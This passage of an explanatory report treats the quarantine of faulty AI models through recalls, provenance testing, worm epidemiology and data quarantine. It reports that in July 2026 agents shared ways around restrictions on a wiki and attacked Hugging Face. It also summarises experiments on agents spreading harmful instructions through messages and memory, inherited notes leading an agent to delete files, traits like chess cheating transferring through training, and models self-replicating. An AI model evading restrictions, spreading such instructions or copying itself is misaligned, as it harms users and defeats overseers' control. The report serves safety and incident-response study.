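OpenAI has not set a date for ending the quarantine. It decides case by case which work may resume, subject to restrictions on the network, the model's instructions and its environment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Such a requirement would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing the service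 but without examining the model.

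## What changes when the thing to be isolated can be copied?

Unlike a patient moved to an isolation ward, a file moved to locked storage may also remain in its old place. Moving a file to another machine means copying it and then deleting the original, and people can forget the second step. OpenAI had to take both steps in July 2026, and it still found another checkpoint days later.

A model is harder to isolate than a patient because it can be copied. Copying also lets a developer do things that no health authority can, such as stop thousands of instances at once or restore last week's version.

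### Where the copies are

A developer can easily have dozens of copies of one model's weights. Every group of computers that serves the model needs a copy, and so does any cloud company that runs it under contract. Researchers may keep copies for testing, and backup systems make more automatically.

Locking one copy doesn't affect the others, and it gives no information about how many there are.

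In one respect, a missed copy is less dangerous than a missed patient. An infected person can infect others on the way home, but a stored file does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable computers.

### Why a recall is the closer comparison

A fault in a model's weights is in every copy from the first day, as it was in the Epic Sepsis Model. The copies need to be recalled, which means someone has to find them. Separating them doesn't remove the fault, just as putting tins from a contaminated batch in separate cupboards doesn't make any of them safe to eat.

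US rules for food and drugs treat such a search differently depending on where the product is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General Provisions* (2016) defines a recall as removing or correcting a product that is already on the market and breaks the law. A "correction" means repairing or destroying the product where it is. If the product never left the firm's control and the firm had released none of that batch, removing it counts only as "stock recovery".

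Locking up OpenAI's prototype was close to stock recovery, because only a few OpenAI staff had used it. An open-weight model would need a full recall. A model that the public uses through the developer's own service falls between the two. The developer still has the weights and can replace them, which resembles a correction, but it can't take back advice that users have already followed.

Recalls often miss part of the product. In November 2025, the US company ByHeart recalled its infant formula during an outbreak of infant botulism. According to the FDA, the US food and drug regulator, investigators then made more than 4,000 shop checks and found recalled formula on sale at over 175 locations in 36 states. Reports of formula on the shelves continued through 26 November, 18 days after the recall began.

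If every check was at a different shop, about 4% of the shops still had the formula. The true share may be higher or lower, because inspectors could have visited some shops twice or focused on those they suspected.

The US rules allow for such failures by requiring firms to plan how they will check that recipients have acted. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* lists five levels of checking, which range from contacting every recipient to contacting none and include one that covers only 2% of them. To contact even 2%, the developer of an open-weight model would need a record of who had downloaded it, and those people may have passed copies on.

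How thoroughly people must search for copies of a faulty model depends on the fault. A recall of baby formula that removes 96% of the tins prevents most of the harm, because each remaining tin feeds one baby for a few days and can't be copied. Removing most copies of some faulty models works equally well. For example, a hospital that forgets to remove a poor sepsis alarm endangers only its own patients. But even one remaining copy of a model that could help people build a biological weapon is dangerous, because whoever has it can make as many more as they like.

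Software is easier to recall than food in one way, because a developer that finds a fault in the weights of one copy knows that all identical copies have it. The developer doesn't need to wait out an incubation period to learn which ones to withdraw. Food inspectors have to test many tins because contamination can vary from one to the next.

### The chance of missing a copy

Quarantine only has to bring R below 1, so it can miss some infected people and still end an outbreak. Missing only 1% of contacts would be an excellent result for contact tracing, but missing 1% of copies would be a poor result in a search for model weights so dangerous that a single copy matters.

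Suppose there are N copies and a search misses each one with probability m. The chance of finding them all is (1 − m)^N, so the chance of missing at least one is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

With 50 copies and a 1% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The table gives this chance for other values.

| Copies (N) | m = 0.1% | m = 1% | m = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
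| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding all 50 copies, a developer would have to reduce m, the chance of missing any given copy, to about 0.1%. Keeping fewer copies in the first place may be easier. At m = 1%, having 10 copies instead of 50 lowers the chance of missing at least one from 39% to 10%.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, meaning that overlooking one copy doesn't make the team more likely to overlook another. But copies are often overlooked for the same reason. Suppose all 50 are in one storage system, and there is a 1% chance that the search team never hears about that system. Each copy still has a 1% chance of being missed. The chance of missing at least one falls from 39% to 1%, but in that 1% of cases the team misses all 50.

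Some copies are also much harder to find than others. Suppose the developer's register lists 48 copies, which the team always finds, and two more are on researchers' own machines, where the team has a 25% chance of missing each. The average miss rate is again 1%, but the chance of missing at least one copy is 44%. Asking the researchers would lower that chance a lot, whereas rechecking the register would not change it because the team already finds every copy listed there.

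The developer may not know N either. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two separate counts, and a developer could do the same with two search teams. Suppose the first team finds 40 copies and the second finds 36, with 30 found by both. The second team has found three-quarters of the first team's copies. If it has also found three-quarters of all copies, there are 48 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about two are still missing. This estimate fails if both teams overlook the same place, such as an old backup system that neither knows about.

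### Finding a model's descendants

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same checksum, so a developer can quickly scan its storage for exact copies of a model. But changing even one number in the weights gives a different checksum, so a fine-tuned, merged or compressed model won't match its parent, even though it may still have the fault.

A developer can use its training records to find the derivative models it made. Records of derivatives made outside the company are poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models there don't name a parent model.

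Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell whether one model derives from another by examining the models themselves. Much of this work is about licences and copyright, but *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) is also meant to help organisations that discover a security problem in one model and need to know which of their other models derive from it.

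If investigators can read both models' weights, they can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, while two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights even if they share a design. The modelDNA tool samples weights at the same positions in both models and measures their similarity. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, where 1 is a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

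Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 published models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time and gave no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. This is a small test. If the true rate of false matches were almost 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 107 pairs.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so the tool searches for the proportions that fit best. The maker of one merged model had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. But investigators have to supply the list of possible parents. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list, the tool attributed 44% of that model to a grandparent.

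Weight comparison becomes less reliable when the descendant has changed a lot. *modelDNA* reports no match for a model whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on two existing similarity measures, including one that modelDNA uses, fell for some fine-tuned models. A newer method's scores stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test.

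If a suspect model runs on somebody else's computers, investigators may only be able to send it questions. Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same random fragments of text and check whether both continue with the same word more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 fairly small models, the method found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

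*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model is related to an original by using 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. The method relies on shared mistakes because shared right answers prove little. On 770 pairs of models, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

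Nikolić and colleagues' older method detected only 19% of these related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. Much of the gap arises because many of the pairs compared a model that received the questions as plain text with one that received them as chat messages. When every model received plain text, their method ranked the pairs slightly better overall than Stemma, though Stemma still detected more related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

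These detection rates are high for a copyright dispute about one model, but low for a search that has to find every derivative. If a faulty model has 20 derivatives and a method has an 88% chance of detecting each one, the chance of finding all 20 is about 8%.

A large search would also produce many false alarms. If it covered a million unrelated models and 1,000 true descendants, a test with Stemma's accuracy would flag about 880 of the descendants and 10,000 unrelated models. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged models would be a true descendant. That may be acceptable for a first screening if investigators can then compare weights. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the score as the only basis for enforcement. Neither they nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against someone deliberately trying to hide a model's origin.

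Distilled models are the hardest to trace, because the student has none of the teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more likely each possible teacher's answers are under the student than under an earlier version of the student. This identified the right teacher almost every time for 19 students the researchers had trained themselves. Without the earlier version, the same measure was right for 29% of the students of one teacher and for none of the students of the other two.

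An investigator often won't have that earlier version. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's current answers and looks for recurring grammatical patterns in them. The researchers tested it on 12 public models that other people had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The method still identified the right teacher for all 12 on each of four sets of questions.

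Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right on mathematics questions, but only three when its "earlier version" had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. It did much worse on everyday conversation.

The twelve-out-of-twelve result is weaker evidence than it looks because the models all have the same teacher and come from only two students. A negative result also doesn't clear a model because, as Jang and colleagues note, it means only that the current answers don't point to any of the candidates.

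All these methods identify models related to the original, but those models might not have its fault. Further training could have removed it, for example. A match is therefore a reason to quarantine a model and test it.

### What copying makes easier

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop every instance without finding the users, because every request goes to those computers. Anthropic, for example, cut off two models worldwide within hours. By comparison, health authorities in 33 countries and territories had to find and monitor the contacts from one small cruise ship.

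A server can also log every request, file and message with the exact time, whereas contact tracers depend on what a patient remembers. Such records helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realise on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's technical report says that both companies had found the same outside storage account, and that Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

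Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one set of credentials for Artifactory. A log that identifies users only by their credentials can't show which of those workloads took a given action.

A developer can also restore a version from before the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas doctors can't return a patient to the day before the infection. Restoring it works only if the developer kept the earlier version somewhere safe and knows when the fault began.

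Copies also allow experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people. A developer can start a thousand pairs of identical instances in a secure test environment, show a suspicious message to one instance in each pair, and compare how the two behave. It can then delete that message and repeat the test with another.

A repair can spread the way an outbreak does. Suppose a developer has to install corrected weights on 1,000 servers, and each server that has the new file sends it to one more in every round. The number of repaired servers doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough. Vaccination is much slower because someone has to manufacture and deliver a dose for each person. But the developer can repair only the servers it controls. People who have downloaded an open-weight model have to install the new version themselves, and some may prefer the old one.

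### How Maersk recovered from NotPetya

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its computer systems in 2017 after an attack by NotPetya, a destructive program that copied itself from machine to machine. Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, said the program infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Computer Weekly.

Banks ordered Maersk's whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The program had run out of machines to infect long before the shutdown was complete. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. Isolation came too late, so Maersk needed a clean copy of what it had lost.

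The most important loss was Active Directory, the database that Windows networks use to decide who may log in to what. Maersk had about 150 servers that each held a copy, and it seems to have relied on them to back one another up. Independent failures would almost never have destroyed every copy, but the servers were all on the same network, so the same program could reach them. One survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

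The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* places this server in Ghana, as many retellings do. Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria, as does another Maersk security chief, Andy Powell, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. Lagos is probably right, since BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* notes that the Ghana version comes from a journalist's reconstruction, not an official forensic report.

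The local administrator took out the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect him and the drive. Banks estimates that this one copy saved as much as four weeks. Restoring Active Directory still took nine days, which Powell considered too slow.

For the ordinary computers, Microsoft found a way to undo the encryption, but only one machine at a time. Banks decided to wipe the machines and install the same clean set of software on all of them, which he thinks saved another eight to ten days. Maersk planned to send the software out on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead sent it over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks.

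According to BTW Media, Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. That is remarkably fast for a company of this size, but it is about 2,000 times as long as the infection took. NotPetya had spread over a working network, which was no longer available for the repair. According to Banks, the business was not fully back online for three months.

An AI developer whose servers still work could replace a faulty model much faster. But it might be in Maersk's position if agents had taken over the systems it would use to send out the repair, much as they took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems in July 2026.

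Maersk's luck with the power cut is a reason to keep a trusted version of a model offline on purpose, along with the software needed to run it. If two backups each have a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is only 1%. But if the trusted version later turns out to have the same fault, every backup is another copy to find, so the developer should keep only a few and record where they are.

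## Can harmful behaviour spread from one AI system to another?

Harmful behaviour can spread between AI systems in two ways. An agent can pass harmful text to other agents, which read it and act on it. A model can also pick up a harmful trait if a developer trains it on another model's outputs. Researchers have produced both kinds of spread in experiments, but there is much less evidence from systems in real use.

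Computer worms caused epidemics long before AI agents existed, and research on them shows how quickly a quarantine of software has to work.

### Computer worms

A computer virus copies itself from one computer to another, usually when people exchange infected files. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that Kephart and White showed that even limited defences work as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. This is the same idea as keeping R below 1.

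Data from real computers supported the theory. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. In *Computers and epidemiology*, Kephart, White and Chess (1993) concluded that central reporting and response within an organisation was an extremely effective defence.

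A worm spreads without anyone's help, which makes it much faster. In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread too fast for people to respond in time. It infected at least 75,000 computers, according to an announcement by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003). Their fuller account, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

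*Internet Quarantine* simulated the spread of an earlier worm, Code Red, to work out what an effective response would have needed. Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. Moore and colleagues compared two strategies, isolation and filtering. With isolation, other computers ignore all traffic from a computer once a monitoring system finds it is infected. With filtering, they block the worm's traffic, whichever computer sends it. To keep Code Red below 1% of vulnerable computers for a day, isolation had to happen less than 20 minutes after each computer was infected, while filtering could start as late as two hours after the first infection.

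The 20-minute limit follows from R. An infected computer tried ten random addresses a second, out of 2³² (about 4.3 billion), and 360,000 of those belonged to vulnerable computers. On average it therefore found a victim every

2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds,

or about 20 minutes. If isolation takes less time than that, each infected computer infects fewer than one other. By the same reasoning, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that a computer with Slammer found a new victim about every 12 seconds, so isolation would have had to take less than 12 seconds.

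Filtering allows more time because detecting a worm once is enough to block every copy. It fails against a worm that rewrites itself, because each copy then looks different.

Those limits assume that every computer takes part. When the simulation placed filters around only 75% of customer networks, Code Red could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable computers in a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because nearly all traffic crosses their networks. But against a worm ten times as fast, even instant filtering by the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%.

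Those 100 providers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers. That would be more than enough to stop any disease discussed so far, but it doesn't stop the worm, because a worm makes so many attempts and an infected computer doesn't recover by itself. At ten times Code Red's speed, one infected computer finds about 700 victims a day while most are still vulnerable. With 1% of the routes still open, it finds about seven, so R over a single day is still far above 1.

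In 2010, Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that internet providers quarantine infected computers and clean them before letting them back online. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, points out that some private networks already tested computers before letting them join, and sent any that failed the test to a restricted part of the network. OpenAI had no such check when it restarted its tests on 7 July 2026.

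### Messages between agents

An agent acts on text that it reads, so a message can spread among agents much as a worm spreads among computers. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* summarises two of the first experiments, both from 2024. In Agent Smith, researchers placed a manipulated image in one simulated agent's memory, and the image spread as agents interacted in pairs. In Prompt Infection, text spread in a similar way as agents copied it to one another.

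In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea and pass it on through ordinary conversation. They gave six agents a shared coding project and told one of them to promote a cause, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over people. An AI model rewrote that agent's instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread the cause best. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file at the end.

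Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Infected agents often edited files to preserve the idea, but rarely did anything more dangerous.

Their second experiment was closer to an epidemic. Agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped each agent's conversation between meetings, so material survived only if an agent saved it to a file. Some of this material told agents to do things ranging from writing an advert to deleting a user's files. Agents that saved it among their own standing instructions infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Those that saved it elsewhere succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it.

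Overall, an infected agent passed the material on in about half of its meetings, so R would exceed 1 once each infected agent met more than two others.

Resistance depended on the message as well as the model. GPT-5.4 resisted messages about AI supremacy, but it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for an action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to both, and when it found such material in its own instructions, it deleted the material and warned the other agent.

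A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions, stopped the spread almost completely. It still worked when the researchers evolved new messages to defeat it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the material. The warning takes almost no effort to add, and it is more like vaccination than quarantine because it protects agents without isolating them.

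The warning may do less against a harmful plan that looks like ordinary work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* tested agents on 20 tasks. When the agents started from scratch, they caused harm in at most one task. The researchers then gave them the same tasks half finished, with earlier steps already heading towards a prohibited action, and told them to continue. The agents carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of tasks, depending on the model, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for it directly. The experiment did not test a warning, or whether the agents would have passed the plan on.

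*AgentWorm* (2026) estimates R for agents by multiplying the share of contacts that lead to infection by the number of contacts per agent. In experiments on chains of up to five agents, the share was 40% to 84%, depending on the model. The paper assumes five contacts per agent, which gives an R of 2.0 to 4.2. With one contact per agent, R would be below 1 for every model.

R also depends on how long an infected session keeps running. Suppose it sends harmful material to six other sessions an hour and half of them adopt it. It infects three an hour, so responders have to stop it within 20 minutes on average to keep R below 1. If it contacts 60 sessions an hour and half still adopt the material, they have two minutes. OpenAI's new rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to confirm an alert, would be too slow in either case, so the first response would have to be automatic.

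When harmful behaviour spreads through messages, quarantine means pausing every session that has read the material and closing the channel that carried it. Filtering out the message could gain time, as it did in the worm simulations, but agents tend to reword what they pass on, so a filter may miss later versions. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, support for AI rights weakened into a vague promise to treat other minds as real. The material that spread most reliably included an instruction to copy it exactly, which should make it easier to filter.

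### Drift without an attack

Groups of agents can also change their behaviour when nobody has planted anything. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated populations in which every agent ran the same model and supported one of two opinions. A population that settled on one opinion when it started evenly split could settle on the other if enough agents held that opinion at the start.

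*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) had agents play repeated three-player games that rewarded exploiting the others. Ordinary agents gradually became more antisocial. Repeating their standing instructions often made this worse, while reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it. This is consistent with the success of the warning in *Mind Viruses*, which described a specific threat, whereas the repeated instructions only restated the agent's role.

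Such drift is harder to quarantine because it may have no first case. The usual calculation of R also fits it poorly, because it treats each contact as a separate chance of infection. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to accept a claim as more of its peers endorsed it. Beliefs spread further in networks where an agent's contacts were also connected to one another than in random networks, as happens when an agent needs to see several peers endorse a belief before adopting it. Splitting up a tightly connected group might therefore limit the spread more than isolating any one agent in it.

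### Shared files and memory

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has written. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another and only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged, such as reports and handover notes. The researchers planted harmful instructions in one document. An assistant that read it could store the instructions in its memory and later reproduce them in a new document, which someone else's assistant would then read.

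The simulated workplaces and households each had 3 to 12 assistants. In the larger ones, the instructions reached 60% to 80% of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight assistants.

The main version of this attack requires assistants to contact a server the attacker controls, so strict limits on outside connections stop it. A version without the server is weaker because assistants summarise or leave out parts of the instructions each time they pass them on. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model, so it could spread less among a mixture of models.

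Harmful instructions can also pass from one session of an agent to the next. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 20 scenarios with 11 frontier models. In the first session, the agent had a harmful goal that it couldn't carry out, but it could leave notes in a memory that survived resets. In the second session, the agent had an unrelated task and no harmful goal. In one example, the agent in the second session followed an inherited note and deleted a folder that contained a team's only copy of its operating instructions.

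The paper's full title adds that auditing or disabling memory is not enough. One likely reason is that agents can also write to ordinary files.

Quarantine therefore has to cover the shared store as well as the agents. Responders would first stop agents from writing to the store, then find out which agents have read the suspect files, and then restore a version from before the first harmful entry. They also need to check those agents' private memories, since an agent can write harmful content from its memory back into the restored store.

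Responders may have more time when harmful behaviour spreads through documents than when it spreads through messages. If people exchange documents about once a day, each step of the spread takes about a day. But waiting doesn't help, since a file stays dangerous until someone deletes it.

Responders also need to know which agents can reach one another, and the official design may not show this. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* examined 14 public systems for testing agents. In one, tests running in separate compartments on the same computer could still exchange information over a default network. Turning off the receiving compartment's network connection stopped this.

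### Cases outside the laboratory

The closest real case involves the message board that OpenAI's agents used before and during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the agents that joined the attack ran the same model and were stuck on similar tasks, so some might have behaved alike without reading one another's messages. Nobody has measured how much of the behaviour the messages caused.

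Agents also used a public wiki called DSEWiki to exchange answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* describes a reconstruction of the wiki's history that found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used a public wiki as a message board.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with tens of thousands of users at its peak. They found several attempts but no evidence that any spread very successfully. They also built a small copy of the site, where methods that had worked in private conversations failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages and were distracted by unrelated posts, and reposts were weaker than the original. Only a version that combined the message with conventional malicious software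 spread moderately well, on one model.

These results suggest that an R of 2 to 4 is too high for networks like Moltbook. They are less reassuring about a company's internal agents, which have good reason to trust one another's messages and files.

### Spread through training

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues named this effect "subliminal learning" in 2025.

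Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, and train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before this training.

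Nief and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment. In the most successful setting that used the model's usual standing instructions, training a student model on 10,000 such answers raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The leading explanation is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student that started from the same weights can reproduce those numbers most easily by changing in the same direction as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. If the two models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot make the student less like the teacher in the trait the teacher learned.

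The effect mostly disappears when the two models have different origins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by an OLMo model with a preference for cats. The Qwen model then chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Traits may still spread between unrelated models, because Aden-Ali and colleagues found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models of different designs.

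A love of cats is harmless, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested three more complex traits in *Beyond Owls* (2026). The student models learned one of them, letter counting, from the teacher model's answers to unrelated instructions, and the other two from lists of numbers.

| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% (before training) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
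| Answers in French if the prompt includes a woman's name | 0% (prompts with a man's name) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat in a chess game that it can't win honestly | 10.9% (before training) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The chess result is the most worrying, because students picked up a teacher's tendency to tamper with a computer system by training on its lists of numbers. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without this tendency cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so the numbers task itself did not cause the tendency.

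In the French result, the student behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger, so a test without the trigger could miss the transferred trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students sometimes pick up a related preference rather than the teacher's own. A test for the teacher's preference would miss the related one.

A trait can also last for several generations of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first one generated, and repeated this for ten generations. All of the first owl-trained model's answers mentioned owls. The share fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the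 standing instructions used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the trait.

Even if the trait fades within a line of models, the number of models with a weak form of it could still grow, because one dataset can train any number of students.

### How far does subliminal learning apply to real products?

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with standing instructions that differed from those used in training. In the wolf experiment, removing the instructions cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

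*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found the effect only with LoRA training, according to Vo and colleagues, but treats this as a clue to how subliminal learning works rather than a reason to dismiss it. Dubiński and colleagues and Vo and colleagues used LoRA too, so their results don't settle whether the effect is a serious risk for a developer that trains all of a model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't say how its training service works, so that result doesn't settle the question either.

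Dubiński and colleagues also strengthened transfer by training most of their students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word or number, which contain more information than its final choice. Without those probabilities, the French trait needed a dataset 50 times as large and still appeared less often. Developers also use such probabilities in distillation, and their datasets can be far larger. Real training might therefore transfer traits less or more strongly than these experiments did. None of the studies documents a harmful trait that reached a product in this way.

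### Quarantining training data

For this route, quarantine should mean keeping all of a suspect model's outputs out of the training of other models, especially those with the same origin, until tests have cleared the suspect model. Checking these outputs for harmful content is not enough, because the number lists would pass any such check. Developers that need the outputs sooner could use them to train a model of a different origin, which lowers the risk but may not remove it.

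The deadline is the start of the next training run that would use the data, which could be weeks away. This makes training the slowest of the routes, but only if the developer knows where each dataset came from. If the developer learns of the fault after training, it must also quarantine the student models and any models trained on their outputs.

The developer should test those students with the same standing instructions used in their training, because the trait may not show otherwise. If the developer doesn't know what to look for, a method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) could help. It identifies a hidden trait from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

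Developers may be able to clean some data instead of discarding it. The same paper cites earlier work which found that transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different words or numbers. Leaving those positions out of training prevents most of the transfer.

Another method combines models trained on several datasets for the same task, so that a trait present in only a minority of them doesn't show. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this hides the trait but doesn't stop individual models from learning it. The trait could reappear if a developer later used one of those models on its own.

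## What can be done about a copy outside the developer's control?

All the quarantines described so far depend on someone controlling the computers that hold the model, its messages or its outputs. If a thief has the weights, or a model has copied itself to an outside server, the people who want to stop the copy lack that control. They can still restrict what the copy needs, mainly networks and chips, and repair the systems it might attack.

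### How fast can a model spread?

In the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*, Keating (2026) imagines a rogue AI that quickly copies itself across the servers it can reach. The copying time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Transferring it would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre connection and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second office connection.

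The copy then needs hardware. A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the memory of specialised chips. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though smaller models need far less hardware.

| Parameters | File size at 8 bits each | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 megabits per second | 80-gigabyte chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
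| 27 billion | 27 GB | 22 seconds | 36 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 98 seconds | 2.7 hours | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 13 |

Compressing the largest model to 4 bits per parameter would halve its file size and reduce the number of chips it needs to seven, though this usually lowers quality somewhat.

Copying takes time, but the number of available chips soon becomes a tighter limit than copying speed. If every copy of the trillion-parameter model made one more copy a day, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten days. Those copies would need more than 13,000 chips, which their owners usually use for other work.

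Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that the size of current models makes their covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, are less confident, because AI data centres move large model files and start up models all the time, so one more might not stand out. The paper also cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is long enough for all ten doublings in the example above. Both views may be right about different places. A terabyte arriving at a dentist's office would be conspicuous, but the office wouldn't have the 13 AI chips needed to run the model.

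A developer can make the first copy harder to steal by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. A service that sends a million 4-kilobyte answers a day sends only 4 gigabytes, while the file of weights is 1 terabyte. A daily limit of 10 gigabytes would leave room for the answers and make stealing the weights take at least 100 days, during which someone might notice. The same limit would delay the theft of a 27-billion-parameter model by only about three days, and it would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a portable drive.

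Viruses mutate as they spread, but a model that copies its own file makes exact copies and so, as Hintze points out, cannot evolve. Responders can therefore recognise every copy by its checksum, unless somebody has trained it further. A model could also reproduce by training a new model on its own outputs, but Hintze considers this technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

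### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is outside its developer's control from the day it is released. A developer can also lose control of a model unintentionally. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing them through file-sharing networks, which have no central server to shut down. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each it took up about 130 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive.

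Developers now deliberately publish much stronger models, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July 2026 attack. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so nobody could withdraw it during the investigation, and nobody could have withdrawn it from an attacker who did the same.

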